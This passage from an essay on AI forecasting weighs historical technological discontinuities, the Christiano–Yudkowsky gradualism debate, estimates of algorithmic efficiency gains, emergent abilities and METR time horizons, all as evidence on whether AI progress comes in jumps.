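The jump in 1919 had a different cause. Ocean liners had held the speed record across the Atlantic and had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner. Aeroplanes had been improving since 1903, but they couldn't compete for this record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest liners averaged by 1909, so with enough range it would have been only six years ahead of the ships.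 Because it lacked that range, the record later jumped by 16 years of aviation progress at once.

This jump was therefore much more predictable than the bomb. Anyone could have predicted it by plotting the speed and range of aeroplanes, though not from a chart of Atlantic crossings. The intercontinental missile was predictable in the same way. Grace points out that an unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first missile with enough range was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin.

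### Correcting for cases chosen because they looked abrupt

AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it studied, but its selection method favoured trends that were likely to contain one. The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions by asking people on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. From these, they favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump. They say the result is at most a loose upper bound on the share of all technologies that make such jumps.

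In a separate estimate, a forecaster took 50 technologies, ranging from aviation to roller coasters, from Wikipedia's collection of technology histories, which wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. The forecaster read about each one and judged whether its progress had ever been discontinuous. Nineteen probably had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50, or 24%, had a big one. The forecaster guessed that about a third of those twelve would pass the stricter test that AI Impacts uses, which would leave four of the 50, or 8%.

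This sample is fairer, but the measurements are worse. One person made all the judgements, mostly from encyclopedia articles, and admitted that an interest in discontinuities might lead to false positives. Some verdicts are doubtful, such as listing the MOSFET, the transistor that made modern chips possible, as a possible big jump. The first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept growing at about the same pace. Wikipedia is also more likely to have a history of a technology that succeeded. AI Impacts had studied eight of the listed technologies and found large, robust jumps in three, which gives the guess of one third some support, though eight is a tiny sample.

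Both 8% and 24% are also chances of a jump at any time in a technology's history. Someone forecasting AGI needs the chance of a jump in the next decade or two, which is much lower. One jump per thousand years is about 1% per decade for any one trend. In the Wikipedia sample, technologies that had a big jump had it an average of 88 years after they began, or after 1750 if they began earlier. Combining this with the 24% gives between 2% and 3% per decade.

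Those rates are for an average technology in an average decade, which AI in the 2020s is not. The forecaster guessed that AI had a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust jump and, if so, about a 2% chance each year. Together, these give roughly 6% per decade. The forecaster based that adjustment on intuition rather than on the list. AI researchers also track hundreds of metrics, so a jump in at least one of them is far more likely than a jump in any particular one.

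### Chess and Go

Chess provides the best-documented long trend in AI. For decades, the Swedish Chess Computer Association has played programs against one another on standard computers and used the results to give them Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating never jumped ahead of its past trend by ten or more years' worth of progress.

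The largest jump in chess programs' performance came in 2008, when they moved four years ahead of their trend. Part of that jump came from a change in measurement, because the association that rated the programs introduced faster computers at the same time as a much stronger program, Rybka 3. Chess programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to better than any human, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*.

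The public remembers 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The Swedish ratings show no large jump around then, but their steady trend is for programs on ordinary computers, so they couldn't have captured Deep Blue, which ran on purpose-built hardware.

A four-year jump is too small to count in the AI Impacts study, but it would matter a great deal to anyone waiting for AGI. Measuring jumps in years also makes large ones nearly impossible in a fast-moving field. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a ten-year jump would require a sudden ten-billion-fold increase. In a field as slow as medieval explosives, a small improvement would have been enough. The lack of large discontinuities in AI is therefore weaker evidence of steady progress than it seems.

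Go is the more contested case. In a list of research projects quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts called hardware-adjusted Go ratings a particularly important case to check. But the early data are poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. The main AI Impacts study doesn't include Go.

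Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made a similar calculation in 2021. From 1980 to 2015, Go programs improved by roughly one stone (the unit of handicap) a year. In 2012 the best ones played like strong amateurs. About four years later, DeepMind's first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger, and extra hardware explained about one of those stones. By this measure, AlphaGo was close to the trend.

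The version of AlphaGo that DeepMind revealed in October 2017 had learned only by playing against itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie, the world's top player. Christiano put it about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At the old rate of about 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five, or a jump of 11 years. He lowered this estimate to about ten years to account for better hardware, and because games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences in rating. That would put Go at the threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

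Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI is likely to be extremely dangerous, distrusted measuring the progress in stones. He thought going from strong amateur to world-class professional in four years was an enormous leap, and he suspected that people had looked for a unit that made it seem predictable. The Elo estimate avoids that problem and does give a bigger jump.

AlphaGo's victory was surprising partly because people hadn't followed the trend. Rémi Coulom, who designed a leading Go program, had expected it to take another decade. Another programmer, Hiroshi Yamashita, had extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was off by only about a year. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* adds that Go programs were already improving through deep learning before AlphaGo, which makes the jump smaller but doesn't eliminate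 it. DeepMind also put far more engineering into the problem than anyone had before. Go had attracted little investment until then, so a single well-funded team could get far ahead.

### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement about Go was part of a longer argument over gradualism, the view that AI will become extremely powerful through many intermediate steps. Christiano argued for this view in a 2018 essay, and the two debated it at length in September 2021.

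Christiano argues that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that the more valuable it is, the more people are already doing that work. They make each improvement as soon as it is worthwhile, so a great version of a technology will usually follow one that was slightly worse and almost as useful. The Wright brothers could surprise the world because few people were trying to fly, and their aeroplane was nearly useless. By the time aircraft mattered, a large industry was building them. Christiano applied this reasoning to AI and predicted that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

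Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version will exist, but he denies that it has to come much earlier or have nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started a self-sustaining reaction, it almost worked but was no use to anyone. Chimpanzees share most of their brain design with humans, but they have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. If an undiscovered method or a threshold separates today's AI from AGI, the impact could come all at once even though the engineering advanced in small steps.

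He also thinks that gradualists benefit from hindsight. After any upheaval, somebody can find a quantity that had been rising smoothly, but that doesn't help if nobody knew beforehand which quantity to watch. Another participant in these discussions asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs, who had not seen the earlier ships.

Christiano's reply about chimpanzees is that evolution wasn't selecting animals for their ability to do science, so that ability could rise suddenly as a side effect of something else. AI companies are directly trying to make their systems useful, and people tend to improve things more steadily when they are trying to. Yudkowsky answers that this only shows AI might develop differently from human intelligence, and is no positive reason to expect steady progress.

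The historical cases give each of them some support. Many of the jumps were in things that few people were trying to improve, which favors Christiano's view. Nobody needed a ship as big as the Great Eastern, whose holds were never full, and the Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high but was of little military use. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities, including less certain ones, in features of products, such as the size of a ship, compared with 0.7 in other metrics. Christiano's argument requires that more effort make a trend smoother, and Grace left open whether it does. Chess, which attracted programmers for decades, fits his view well.

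The first transatlantic telegraph cable is hard to reconcile with his view. It was certainly a poor prototype, since it took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. But for short messages, the cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend. If valuable projects always attracted plenty of people, a better cable should have followed quickly. It took eight years, mostly for lack of support, and might have taken much longer without one determined businessman, Cyrus Field.

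Superconductors fit Yudkowsky's view even better. Physicists had been raising the record temperature slowly since 1911, and they thought their best theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a new kind of material that worked at around that limit, and in 1987 a related material worked above 90 kelvin. A slightly worse version did come first, as Christiano would expect, but only by a year.

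The flight of 1919 shows that a jump caused by a threshold can still be foreseeable. This partly answers the complaint about hindsight, because anyone who thought to look at aeroplanes could have found the useful trend beforehand. Forecasting the atomic bomb in 1935 would have been much harder, because there was no record of gradually improving nuclear explosives to extrapolate from.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews reasons why AGI might be an exception, including the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, and finds none of them convincing. Another of these reasons is that AGI could be the first of its kind, with no earlier trend to break. AI Impacts replies that any important new ability should also affect something people already measure, such as how well resources can be turned into profit. If AGI replaces AI that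 is only slightly worse, those broader measures should rise gradually. The reply is sensible, but it assumes that the slightly worse AI will exist, which Yudkowsky disputes.

The two men's deeper disagreement is about AI itself. Christiano thinks modern AI differs from AGI mostly in degree, so a large industry can close the gap by improving what it has. In that case, chess is a reasonable guide. Yudkowsky thinks important insights are still missing. If he is right, we can't use the ratings of existing systems to predict how good the first system built on those insights will be, just as nobody could have used the strength of TNT to predict the strength of the first atomic bomb.

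## Has AI improved by many small steps or a few large ones?

Yudkowsky believes AGI needs more big inventions, which is easier to judge if we know how much inventions have contributed so far. The answer depends on whether we count improvements or measure their effects. Improvements are frequent, though they come in bursts separated by long waits. But among the methods researchers have tested, two account for most of the compute that language-model developers had saved by 2023. Even those savings arrived gradually, because both methods saved more compute as training runs grew.

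### Records in nine fields

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examines 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks and identifies each one that beat the previous best score. Its nine datasets range from superconductors and protein structures to Formula 1 racing and a laboratory experiment in which people took turns improving a wheel. The AI data come from Papers with Code, a website that tracked published results, and cover 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms. The same three patterns appeared in every field.

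Records came in bursts, and most attempts were made during a few very long waits between records. If every attempt had the same chance of setting a record, extremely long waits would almost never happen. They were more common in the data, where the chance of a wait fell as a power of its length, with an exponent between 2 and 3. With an exponent of 2, a wait ten times as long is a hundred times less likely.

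The number of records also grew more slowly than the number of attempts, though faster than luck alone would produce. If every attempt is an independent random guess, the hundredth has a 1% chance of being the best so far, the thousandth has a 0.1% chance, and the number of records after n attempts is roughly the natural logarithm of n. At the other extreme, every attempt builds on the current best and has the same chance of beating it, so records grow in proportion to n. Yin and Wang's model puts the number of records between these extremes, near n/ln n.

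| Records grow as | After 1,000 attempts | After 10,000 attempts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln n | 6.9 | 9.2 | 1.3 times |
| n/ln n | 145 | 1,086 | 7.5 times |
| n | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times |

These formulas show how the number of records grows, but the actual number could be some multiple of each figure. The multiple doesn't affect the last column.

The third pattern is that the more attempts a task had gone without a record, the more it tended to take to reach the next one. A recent record made another more likely soon afterward. The effects of early luck therefore persisted, so two tasks in the same field could end up with very different numbers of records. The spread between tasks grew roughly in proportion to the average number of records. This makes a task's progress easier to predict in the near future than in the distant future.

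Differences in task difficulty could explain part of this third pattern, since a long wait may simply be a sign of a hard task. The AI data are also thin, with an average of 27 algorithms per task compared with about 2,800 submissions per contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. The true number of attempts at each AI task is surely much higher, because researchers rarely publish algorithms that fail.

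### Radical resets and small refinements

Yin and Wang explain all three patterns with a simple model. Each solution consists of many components, and its score is a weighted sum of the components' scores. A radical attempt replaces every component at random, like designing a racing car from scratch. An incremental attempt starts from the best existing solution and changes one component, such as the tyres. When somebody finds better tyres, the search moves on to the next component.

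This produces bursts because a success opens up a component that nobody has worked on recently, where improvements are easy to find. It produces long waits because each failed attempt is evidence that the current version is hard to beat. If Q attempts have passed since the last record, the model gives this approximate chance that the next record is at least w attempts away:

chance = Q ÷ (Q + w)

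After 50 attempts without a record, there is an even chance of waiting at least 50 more and a one-in-ten chance of waiting at least 450 more. (The formula holds only while w is small compared with the total number of attempts.)

Refinements set nearly all the records in this model. If half of 1,000 attempts are radical, its growth formula gives about 72 records from refinements and three or four from radical attempts. The model's main predictions hold whatever the share of radical attempts, even if every attempt is a refinement. Long plateaus followed by bursts, which many people take as a sign of rare breakthroughs, can therefore come from small steps alone. Yin and Wang didn't classify the real solutions as radical or incremental, so their data can't show which kind produced the bursts in AI.

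They did test another of the model's predictions, that progress speeds up when people can see and copy the best solution. In a series of programming contests, some phases were open and others kept solutions secret for two days. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records in the same amount of time. In closed data-science contests, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to the number of attempts so far. Leading AI companies now keep many of their methods secret, so the same logic suggests that these companies can keep refining their methods while outsiders depend more on rare leaps.

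The study has two limits as evidence about AI timelines. First, it counts attempts instead of years. A wait of 1,000 attempts lasts ten years if researchers make 100 attempts a year, but only a month if they make 12,000. A growing field can therefore keep setting records at a steady yearly pace even as each one takes more attempts. Second, the study ignores the size of each record, so AlexNet's leap in 2012 would count the same as an improvement of a hundredth of a percentage point.

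### The 22,000-fold estimate

Compute-equivalent gain measures an improvement by how many times less compute the new method needs to match the old method's result. If the old method takes six months on a certain computer and the new one takes two months, the gain is 3. If another method then halves the compute, the total gain is 6.

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered the errors of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 at predicting standard texts, and fitted variants of this formula:

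error = E + A ÷ (N × e^(gt))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(ht))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the time in years. The rates g and h describe how quickly better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters or had been trained on more text. E, A, B, α and β are constants. According to the fit, the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold.

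Ho and colleagues call that extrapolation naive, and no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000. We also can't use the formula to judge whether progress came in steps, because it assumes that methods improve at a steady rate. When they allowed the rate to change once, only a break at the start of 2017 made a pronounced difference. That would fit the arrival of the transformer, but they had little data from before 2017. They estimated the transformer's own gain at only 7.2, or about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale, so most of the total would have come from other improvements.

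Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers decide how much data to use after they have seen how good their methods are, which can bias estimates of progress. A company with excellent methods may get by with less data. This makes data look less useful than it is, so the formula overstates the effect of time. In controlled experiments the data exponent β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. If this bias explains the whole difference, they overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, and the compute needed would halve every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the bias could also run the other way if the companies with the most data have the best methods.

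### Taking a transformer apart

Experiments can avoid this problem because the researcher chooses both the method and the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in an older version of one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

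Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers to keep them in a manageable range. A better procedure for adjusting the parameters gave 1.67, a better way to represent word order gave 1.44, and a newer version of the simple function inside each layer gave 1.17. Different schedules for shrinking the parameter adjustments during training changed the result by less than 5%.

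When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once, they measured a gain of only 1.33 for the modern version, though multiplying the separate results had predicted 3.55. They compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

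They also compared the transformer with its main predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. At this small scale, the transformer's gain was a factor of 7.9. Published estimates for methods they didn't test add a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, up to 3 for better training data, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into fragments. Multiplying these four factors gives about 76, far below 22,000.

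### Why some gains appear only at large scale

The missing gains could be in larger models, so Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each type:

error = 1.9 + a × C^(−b)

The part of the error above the floor of 1.9 shrinks in proportion to C^−b, where C is training compute and b was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. Ten times the compute therefore cuts that part of the error by about 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a transformer.

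Because of that small difference, when a transformer's compute rises tenfold, an LSTM's must rise about 24-fold to match it (10^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 24). The transformer's gain thus grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute. The gain was 7.9-fold at the error used in the ablation experiments and 29-fold at a lower error, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold.

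A transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the refinements since 2017 help about equally at every scale, while the switch from LSTMs to transformers helps more the larger the model is.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose value depends on scale, a better rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published a rule that, with ten times the compute, makes the model about 5.4 times larger and the text only 1.9 times longer. In 2022 DeepMind researchers, using a model they called Chinchilla, showed that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. The two rules perform about the same at some scales, but Kaplan's wastes more and more compute as models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues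 calculated the gain from switching rules using published formulas and didn't measure it. They also don't know which rule the developers of many past models followed.

At the compute levels of 2023, their total gain since 2012 is 3,360. Because gains multiply, the way to divide up the credit is to add their logarithms:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
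| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two rows add up to 3.12, which is 88% of 3.53. Dividing the gains themselves would be misleading. Together, the two changes give a gain of about 1,300, which is only 39% of 3,360, so this method would attribute the other 61% to the remaining factor of 2.6.

Gundlach and colleagues take this as evidence that progress comes more in jumps than smooth trends suggest. They are right about inventions, but the results improved steadily. Developers adopted the transformer once, and its advantage over the LSTM then kept growing for years because they kept buying more compute. On a chart of efficiency over time, this would look like a steady stream of new methods.

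People who didn't increase their compute gained much less from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount by today's standards, better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20. That is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years.

An important method may look mediocre in a small test, so a shortage of compute can delay its discovery as well as its benefits. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, argues that such a method becomes hard to miss once researchers have more compute. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, somebody would notice even a badly built one, because it might still beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one.

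*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) accepts that past methods favoured large scale, but suggests that developers' incentives may explain this more than technical limits do. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would use it well. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs. Nobody has tested how many such methods exist.

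### Progress compared with what?

When a method's gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that invents nothing new and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with ever more compute. It would be correct to say that the company's efficiency grows by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, and also that it doesn't grow at all compared with an ordinary transformer, because that gain stays at a factor of two.

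A forecaster who adds the 63% to the growth in compute would therefore be counting on improvements that the company's current design already includes. Future progress depends on gains over the best methods in use today, and rapid progress relative to a 2012 method doesn't guarantee such gains.

The rate of progress also depends on the level of performance being measured. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy in image recognition, roughly AlexNet's level, halved every 7.7 months. The compute needed to reach 88%, near the best models of the time, halved every 0.67 months, more than eleven times as fast.

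### How reliable is the 88%?

The largest model in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, some 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. The figure of 352 comes from extending the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, more than 10,000 times the compute of any training run, so small errors in the exponents matter a great deal. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the results at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed. The two large changes still account for most of the gain across that range, so their importance is much better established than the size of the total gain.

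The match with the 22,000-fold estimate has also worsened. An earlier version of the study, which Forethought used, gave a 21,400-fold gain by 2025. The current version gives 3,360-fold by 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues put the remaining gap at 6.5-fold. But their total starts in 2012, while the 22,000-fold estimate covers only 2014 to 2023. Halving every eight months for eleven years would give a gain of about 93,000-fold, so the gap over the same period is closer to 28-fold. Much of the 22,000-fold estimate remains unexplained, unless it was too high.

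The transformer's share also looks larger because Gundlach and colleagues compared it with a plain LSTM and left out improved LSTMs from later years. Including intermediate designs would divide the same total gain into smaller steps. They also found little published advice on training LSTMs at larger scales, and better training settings might narrow the gap.

But they may have underestimated the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which they assumed was a constant 2. Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7 at 10²² operations and another that found 20 at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grew with scale. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total to about 11,800, and three changes would account for about 97% of it.

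### Better data and newer estimates

None of these experiments tested training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, reports an attempt to do so for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers chose a public model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of design and text. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data gave a gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 from newer model designs.

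All of these designs were transformers, so the experiment shows only what happened after the switch to transformers. Improvement came from many modest changes, such as collecting more of the web and filtering it better. It was also uneven, and one newer collection, the Pile, did worse than its predecessor on these tests. The gains overlapped, as they did in the ablation experiments. If the two separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold had multiplied, efficiency would have improved 44-fold. Using the newest data and the newest design together improved it only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57 times a year.

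These models were also small, and the researchers tested them mostly on easy multiple-choice questions. Careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can learn from poor text without much harm. Some of the most important design changes don't appear as savings because they were meant to stop very large training runs from failing.

Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is harder to explain by two large steps. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of that gain came from replacing LSTMs. Chinchilla rebalancing could explain only a small part of it, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the four refinements they combined improved efficiency by only a factor of 1.33. Better data and methods from after 2023 might account for some of the rest.

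Other recent estimates are higher still. Anson Ho, who co-led the 22,000-fold study, guesses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that the compute needed for a given ability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. His estimate includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold a year, but its main method assumes that gains are the same at every scale.

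| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57 | Public data and designs at small scale, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Selected methods compared with an LSTM, 2012–2023 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5 | Training to GPT-2's level, 2019–2026 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | Predicting standard texts, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | Combined benchmark scores, mostly pretraining |
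| Epoch AI | 10 | Best guess for all training, including post-training |

Small differences between the yearly figures compound, so over ten years a gain of 2.1 times a year becomes about 1,700 times, and 10 times a year becomes ten billion times. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that disagreement over the yearly figure is the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without more compute.

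Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent methods together explain much of the measured progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released nearly six years later, have fairly similar designs, yet a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer one about a million times more efficient. New designs alone can't plausibly explain that. Growing compute doesn't seem to be enough either, because AI's abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data more likely explains that year's improvement.

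Post-training is the biggest gap in this evidence. An estimate that Epoch AI cites puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10 on some science and mathematics benchmarks, which would make training models to reason another large step. Forethought suspects this gain also grows with scale, since a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before it can learn from rewards. But nobody has published a curve showing how the gain changes with compute, like the one for LSTMs and transformers, and developers release too little data on post-training for outsiders to work one out.

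## Do abilities appear suddenly when computing power grows smoothly?

Individual abilities sometimes appear suddenly, especially on tests that give no partial credit. Measures that average over many abilities have risen more smoothly. Their biggest irregularity is a speed-up in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived.

### The claim of 2022 and the reply of 2023

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that simply extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict such abilities. Typically, models do no better than random guessing until they reach a certain size, and then do much better. In an example from *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on a benchmark, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with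 175 billion scored 80%.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that sudden jumps in ability might be an illusion created by harsh scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that marking each answer right or wrong produces sharp jumps, while the probability that the same models give to the correct text rises smoothly and predictably.

Imagine a task with 20 steps, in which a single mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p²⁰:

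| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 90% adds only 11 percentage points to the chance of completing the task, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds 46. A researcher who saw only the right-hand column could easily think that the ability appeared late and suddenly.

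*Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that large gaps between the tested models make this worse. The model that got 80% was 13 times the size of the one that got 8%, so nobody could see what happened in between. If each answer on that benchmark had taken three steps, the three scores would correspond to accuracy of about 22%, 43% and 93% per step. Accuracy per step would then have improved slightly more slowly between the two larger models than between the two smaller ones, for the same proportional increase in size.

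But users usually care about the whole task, and a single error can invalidate a proof or stop a program from running. Gradual improvement can therefore produce a real jump in usefulness. The jump is less sharp when a person can easily find and fix the error, because a nearly correct result then has some value too.

The 2023 reply is therefore more useful to forecasters than to users. Anyone who knows that a model's reliability per step has reached 95% and is still rising can predict the jump. But they have to know which steps to measure, and Yudkowsky's complaint is that people tend to find the smooth trend only afterwards.

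### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some measures change smoothly because they measure the wrong thing. It criticizes the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so that lower is better. On a test with four options per question and the right answers spread evenly among them, a model that always gives every option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, and one that is always certain of the first option averages 1.5. Both models ignore the question and are right a quarter of the time, so a model can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about the subject.

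The same paper found that abilities appeared once a model's error at predicting text fell to a threshold, and that the threshold remained when abilities were scored with continuous measures. That makes the timing partly predictable, since researchers can use scaling laws to estimate how much compute it takes to reach a given error. But nobody knows the threshold for an ability that no model has yet.

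*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities arrived abruptly and at random, even though the overall error fell smoothly. By altering a handful of attention heads, the components that let a transformer draw on other parts of its input, the researchers got a model to show an ability earlier than it would have in normal training. This suggests that the model already had most of what it needed and was missing one small piece.

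The paper points to a hypothesis that fits both observations. A model learns a huge number of separate skills, each abruptly but at different times. If there are 10,000 equally important skills, learning one moves the average by only a hundredth of a percentage point, so the average seems to rise smoothly.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats abrupt improvements on particular tasks as hard to predict from smaller models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that the debate has shifted from whether a measure is continuous to whether it reflects mastery of the task. It also describes a more skeptical view, that the supposedly new abilities come from combining memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

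If AGI requires thousands of skills, most of the progress towards it should look gradual when averaged across them. But a job that needs all of those skills resembles the 20-step task, because lacking just one could prevent an AI from doing it.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon tries to put very easy and very hard tasks on one scale, by using the time that a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

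chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

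Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar. The preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success but only about 3 hours at 80%. A curve through those two points would put 95% success at about half an hour, although METR's tasks can't test such high reliability accurately. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability.

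In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its original set of 170 tasks with a new set of 228 and recalculated how long the best horizon takes to double:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

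(METR didn't test the models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so the first row uses their old results in both columns.)

The table suggests that progress sped up, but part of the change comes from using a new set of tasks. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. The periods also overlap, so the three rows aren't independent evidence.

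Equal ratios of human time also don't always mean equal differences in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1's was about 40 minutes in December 2024, which means much of the growth in that period was within the range where the horizon is easiest to extend.

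That can't explain everything, because horizons kept growing quickly afterwards. They doubled about every 100 days, from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. But the 12-hour figure is very rough. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval give doubling times of about 140 and 60 days.

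### Long tasks and messy work

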